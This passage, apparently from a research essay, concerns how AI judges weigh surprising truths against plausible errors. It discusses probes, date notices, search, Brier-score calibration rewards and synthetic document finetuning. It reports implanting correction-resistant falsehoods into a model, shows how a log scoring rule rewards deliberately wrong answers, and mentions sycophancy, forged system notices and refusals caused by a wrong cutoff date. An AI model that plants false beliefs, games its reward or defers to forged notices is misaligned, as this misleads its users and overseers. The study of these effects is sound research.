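The first two statements can't distinguish the explanations, and neither could thousands more like them. The researchers should therefore train a probe only on such uncontroversial statements and test it on surprising truths and popular errors. An AUC near 1 would mean the probe detects truth, and an AUC near 0 would mean it detects common belief.

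A low score would not prove that the model lacks a separate signal for truth, because the probe might have learned the wrong signal. After a low score, the researchers should train a second probe on all four kinds of statement and test it on new topics. Von Klinski and colleagues succeeded with conflicting examples, which suggests that this could work.

The model must also have a way to know the answer. If it believes that Venus is the nearest planet, a low score for Mercury is not evidence about common belief in general. The researchers could keep only claims that the model gets right after reasoning or reading the evidence.

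Famous misconceptions are too easy for testing whether a model represents truth separately from plausibility. Models have read many articles debunking the idea that people use only ten percent of their brains, so the true answer is also the one educated people give. True answers about misconceptions also often begin with a denial, so the wording can give them away. Namjoo and colleagues wanted false answers that also sounded like denials, but these are easy to get wrong. They warned the model that wrote them against examples like "No, the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon", which is true.

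New results that overturn expert opinion are better test material. A model trained before October 2026 would have learned that the 3SUM hypothesis was probably true. Researchers could show it either the correct refutation or a copy with a subtle mistake, and measure the truth signal for the claim that the hypothesis is false before and after. If the signal tracks the evidence, it should rise more after the correct refutation. If it rises equally after both, the model is responding to how convincing a refutation looks. This test would work only with models that can find the mistake.

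Such results are rare, but researchers can calculate new surprising truths. For example, they could invent a solar system with circular orbits and ask which planet is on average nearest to the outermost one. The answer is always the innermost planet, though the neighbouring one sounds right. Because the solar system is invented, there is no common belief about it for a model to repeat. The test would need many unrelated kinds of puzzle, because the answer to any one kind is no longer surprising to a model that has learned the trick. The probe should be trained on some kinds and tested on others.

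## Ways to make judgment follow truth

Probes are not yet reliable enough to correct a judge's verdicts, and steering a model against plausibility bias has mostly replaced some mistakes with others. Developers can also tell a model the date, let it look things up, reward it for stating its confidence accurately, or train it on new facts. Some of these remedies make a model less likely to reject surprising truths, but partly by making it easier to fool.

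### Telling the model the date

The easiest remedy is to add a few sentences to the system prompt. The 9 November version of the prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives May 2026 as the end of the model's reliable knowledge. Claude should answer as "a highly informed individual in May 2026 would" if talking to someone from today's date. On questions such as who holds an office, it should give its latest information and warn that this may be outdated. It should neither confirm nor deny later events that it can't verify without a search.

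An informed person is a good comparison. Someone who has spent six months at an Antarctic base without news expects to have missed something, and wouldn't tell visitors that an election they mention never took place.

However, even without searching, a model can tell that a report of a cabinet reshuffle is more likely to be true than a report that France has abolished its army. If it refuses to confirm or deny either one and answers "I can't know" to both, it avoids false denials but withholds a useful judgment.

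The Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave, lists outdated information among the reasons to express uncertainty. Its October 2025 edition ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

ChatGPT's response about the capture of Maduro, "That didn't happen", belongs at the bottom of the ranking. But the ranking doesn't determine how sure a model must be before it drops the hedge, because different point values can fit the same ranking. Suppose hedging loses one point when the answer is right and gains nine when it is wrong. A confident answer is then better only if it has more than a 90% chance of being right. If hedging gains only one point when the answer is wrong, anything above 50% is enough.

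According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Such guidance also affects how models respond to true but unfamiliar news, which they can mistake for a false premise.

Models don't always follow written guidance. OpenAI calls its Model Spec a target, and *SpecEval* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively eager to please, even though the Model Spec discourages this. OpenAI traced the problem partly to an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Instructions also work better on some models than on others, as Pęzik and colleagues found when they told models to admit ignorance.

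A wrong cutoff date can also do harm. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a user called dmarkin reported that GPT-5.4's built-in prompt gave its cutoff as June 2024. The model cited this prompt and declined to "state reliably" anything later. Its documented cutoff is 31 August 2025, so the wrong date made it reject up to fourteen months of knowledge. Another participant reproduced the behaviour.

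People who build AI judges usually use the model through a programming interface (API). Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that updates to its chat prompts do not apply to the API, so developers have to supply the date themselves. The published prompts also cover only some chats with web search turned off.

A notice to withhold judgment should not make a model gullible, because the notice applies equally to true and false reports. The more likely drawback is that the model will abstain more often, which was also the main effect when researchers told models to verify passages about recent events. A notice announcing a particular event is riskier, because a model that accepts such notices might also accept a forged one. Anthropic's prompt includes such a notice, about the two suspended Claude models, but it also has an instruction to be cautious about text in a user's message that is supposedly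 from Anthropic.

A company's prompts and specifications show how it wants a model to behave, but not how often their wording helps the model recognize surprising truths. Researchers could measure this by giving the same model surprising reports, half of them true, with and without that wording.

### Searching, calculating and checking proofs

A search can give a model information about events after its training cutoff. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to use a tool when they aren't confident enough. In one of its examples, a model asked for the population of Paraguay should search the web, and quoting the 2022 census from memory counts as a violation because the figure is probably out of date. *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, an unofficial comparison of Anthropic's prompts, shows that by April 2026 Anthropic had added a section named "search_first" ahead of all the other behaviour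 rules.

A rule to search before denying anything would have prevented ChatGPT's mistake about Maduro, made after an automated system left out the search. But the rule is one-sided if the model can still accept claims without searching. Suppose the hypothetical judge from earlier, which was lenient with plausible claims and strict with surprising ones, reaches the right verdict 95% of the time when it searches, whatever the claim.

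| Claims | Share accepted with no search | Searching before rejecting | Searching every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible and true | 95% | 99.8% | 95% |
| Plausible and false | 20% | 24% | 5% |
| Surprising and true | 60% | 98% | 95% |
| Surprising and false | 2% | 7% | 5% |

If the judge searches only before rejecting a claim, this almost eliminates wrong rejections, but it can't reduce how many false claims the judge accepts, because the judge never checks the claims it accepts. This hardly matters for surprising claims, since the judge accepted few false ones to begin with, but among plausible claims it accepts nearly a quarter of the false ones.

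Searching every time takes more time and money. It is worthwhile if the chance that a search will correct an error, multiplied by the harm the error would do, outweighs the time and money spent on the search. If a wrong verdict is 1,000 times as bad as spending that time and money, searching breaks even when it corrects one error per 1,000 searches.

The evidence that search improves ordinary accuracy is strong, since chatbots did much worse on the day's news without it. Walters and colleagues came closer to testing surprising truths by asking about facts that had changed since the models learned them. Models with search usually gave the current answer, but a change such as a footballer's transfer is not very surprising.

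A judge can check some claims by calculating the answer. To find which planet is nearest to Earth on average, it can write a short program that moves each planet around its orbit, measures its distance from Earth at every step and averages the results. The program shows that Mercury is nearer than Venus, even though that sounds implausible.

The Model Spec has a similar example about MD5 hashes, strings of 32 characters that a fixed procedure computes from a text. A model may remember the hash of "hello", which appears all over the web. For "gremlin", it should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. One of the example's bad answers gives the hash of "hello" instead. A reader can't spot the mistake by looking, because one hash looks as plausible as another.

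Proof checkers help most, because they can reduce both kinds of error at once. The Lean check that supported the surprising refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis would also have exposed a faulty proof. However, proof checkers work only on claims that someone can state formally. Both proof checks and calculations can also answer the wrong question, as a database query did in the solar-cell experiment.

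Tools therefore need not make a judge gullible if the judge checks what they did. But they can make it too sceptical if it assumes that any claim the tools can't confirm is false. Most true claims have no formal proof, and a search index may not yet include the first reports of an event.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

A model that uses tools only when it is unsure has to know when it is unsure, and ordinary training doesn't teach this well. A common scheme gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, however confident the model is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its answer together with a probability q that the answer was right, and rewarded it by

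reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score. A right answer with full confidence earns 1 and a wrong one with full confidence earns −1. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0.

This reward makes honesty the best policy. Suppose the model believes its answer has a probability p of being right. If it states q, the penalty it expects is

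p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the (q − p)² term depends on the confidence the model states, and it is zero when q equals p. For example, a model that is 80% sure has an expected reward of 0.64 if it states 80%, 0.60 if it states 100%, and 0.55 if it states 50%.

When q equals p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer to which it assigns the highest probability of being right.

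A scoring rule that rewards honesty in this way is called "proper". Some other proper rules fail when combined with a reward for correctness. With a logarithmic score, the expected reward for an honest model is

p + p ln(p) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Suppose a model earns one point for a correct answer, minus a logarithmic penalty based on its stated confidence. If it states its confidence accurately, its expected reward is 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong, but −0.19 for one with an even chance of being right. A model less than about 65% sure of its best answer would therefore do better to give a deliberately wrong one and state 0% confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier score prevents this because its penalty is bounded. But if the Brier penalty counted double, a deliberately wrong answer would still beat any answer with less than an even chance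 of being right.

Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model had to notice when evidence was missing. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

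| Questions | Reward in training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (original model) | 39.7% | 53 points | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | None (original model) | 53.3% | 40 points | 0.54 |
| Six other sets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 46 points | 0.50 |
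| Six other sets | Correctness and Brier score | 56.2% | 21 points | 0.68 |

The model trained only for correctness had an AUC of 0.50, which means its confidence did not help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Its calibration error was 37 points, which is what a model with 63% accuracy would get by saying "100%" every time. The Brier reward removed nearly all of this error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other datasets, a calibration error of 21 points remained.

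Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the model trained only for correctness was asked to analyse its uncertainty first, its calibration error fell just from 37 to 34 points. The new model's answers averaged 249 tokens with the analysis and 113 without it, compared with 92 for the model trained only for correctness. Without the analysis, the new model's calibration error was 9 points. A separate classifier trained to predict which answers were right did nearly as well as the new model, with errors of 7 points on HotpotQA and 24 on the other datasets, but it required training and running a second large model.

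Users might never see the stated probability, since OpenAI's Model Spec recommends phrases such as "I think" over percentages unless someone asks for them. A system could still use the probability to decide when to search.

The Brier reward penalises gullibility and disbelief equally. Giving a false claim a 90% chance of being true incurs a penalty of 0.81, as does giving a true claim a 10% chance. But Damani and colleagues tested ordinary accuracy and calibration and did not sort the questions by how surprising their answers were.

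### A training set balanced over the four cells

Training on ordinary questions may leave a model badly calibrated on surprising claims, even with a Brier reward, because such claims are rare. Suppose half of the surprising claims in training are true, but the model gives each a 10% chance of being true. By the formula above, this mistake lowers the average reward on those claims by (0.5 − 0.1)², or 0.16. If only 2% of the training claims are surprising, correcting it would raise the overall average reward by about 0.003, a difference that random variation in training could easily hide. If half of the training claims are surprising, the gain would be 0.08.

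Plausibility is also a good guide to ordinary claims. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 97% of the plausible ones and 36% of the implausible ones were true. A judge that gave these probabilities without looking at any evidence would be perfectly calibrated on that set. In a set where half of the implausible claims were true, its probability for those claims would be 14 points too low.

The reward also depends on how answers are judged correct. If the answer key contains a popular error, a Brier reward trains the model to be confident in that error. If human raters judge the answers, their preference for typical answers can have a similar effect.

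A training set could instead contain equal numbers of plausible truths, plausible errors, surprising truths and surprising errors. A model that judged by plausibility alone would then be right only half the time, so it would have to use other information to score higher. Each claim should come with evidence, such as news reports or a calculation. Some surprising claims should appear twice, once with strong evidence and once with weak evidence, so that the model learns to assign the same claim different probabilities depending on the evidence.

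Such a set would be expensive, because surprising truths are hard to find and people would have to check them carefully. It could also make the model gullible by teaching it that half of all surprising claims are true. Suppose a model trained this way gives a surprising claim a 70% chance, which is odds of 7 to 3. If only one in ten such claims is true where the model is in use, Bayes' rule gives

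(7 / 3) × (1 / 9) = 7 / 27

or a probability of about 21%. Developers could make this correction after training. Alternatively, they could vary the share of true claims during training and tell the model what it is, so that the model learns to make the correction itself.

For factual claims, this is only a proposal. Somewhat encouragingly, Shaikh and colleagues largely removed plausibility bias from judgments of syllogisms by penalising it in training.

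### Training on written documents

Developers can also train a surprising fact into the model itself. *Believe It or Not*, from October 2025, tests a method called synthetic document finetuning:

1. Researchers describe a world in which the fact is true, including background and consequences.
2. A language model writes about 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers.
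3. The researchers mix these with 40,000 ordinary web pages, which helps to keep the model from bringing up the fact in unrelated conversations.
4. They train the model on the mixture.

The experiment implanted 24 falsehoods, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then tested whether the model acted on each falsehood, for example when writing code for a smart oven, and whether it could defend the claim. Most of the implanted beliefs held up when the researchers told the model it had just been trained on something false, and when another model argued against the beliefs over four turns. In a separate test of six falsehoods on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning hardly weakened the beliefs either.

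Falsehoods stated only in the system prompt did much worse. The model used them in its work but often abandoned them when challenged. This suggests that models may also abandon notices about recent events when challenged, although abandoning the falsehoods was correct.

The documents implanted plausible falsehoods about recent events firmly, but flagrant falsehoods less securely. After training on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law in physics problems, but it could still identify the claim as false when asked to criticise a text that made it. The researchers also trained probes to find implanted falsehoods in a smaller model. The probes caught most of them, but missed every false event from after the training cutoff and three of the five from before it.

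The method should therefore work on many surprising news events, because they contradict nothing in the training data. A discovery that overturned basic physics would probably be harder to implant than a plausible error. The study doesn't test this directly, because it used only falsehoods to test how deeply the model held an implanted claim. It did implant 20 true facts, but only as a comparison for the probes.

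For events after the model's training cutoff, the researchers chose surprising real news, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and trained the model on documents in which the events hadn't happened. Before this training, the model declined to answer about half of the open-ended questions about these events. When it did answer, it already tended to favour the false versions, because they were more plausible. After training, it declined only about 20% of the questions, so the documents replaced some admissions of ignorance with false denials.

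The style of the documents may also matter. They contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and one of the probes relied partly on features associated with how normal a text seemed. A developer who wants a model to learn a surprising truth might therefore do better with documents that mention it in passing, the way people mention facts they take for granted.

This remedy is designed to change particular beliefs, not how readily a model accepts claims in general. Those beliefs then resist correction whether they are true or false. Developers would have to check each fact before training, because a judge with an implanted error might use it to overrule a correct answer key. The method is also a poor choice for facts that may soon change, such as who runs a company, because a dated document in the prompt is much easier to replace.
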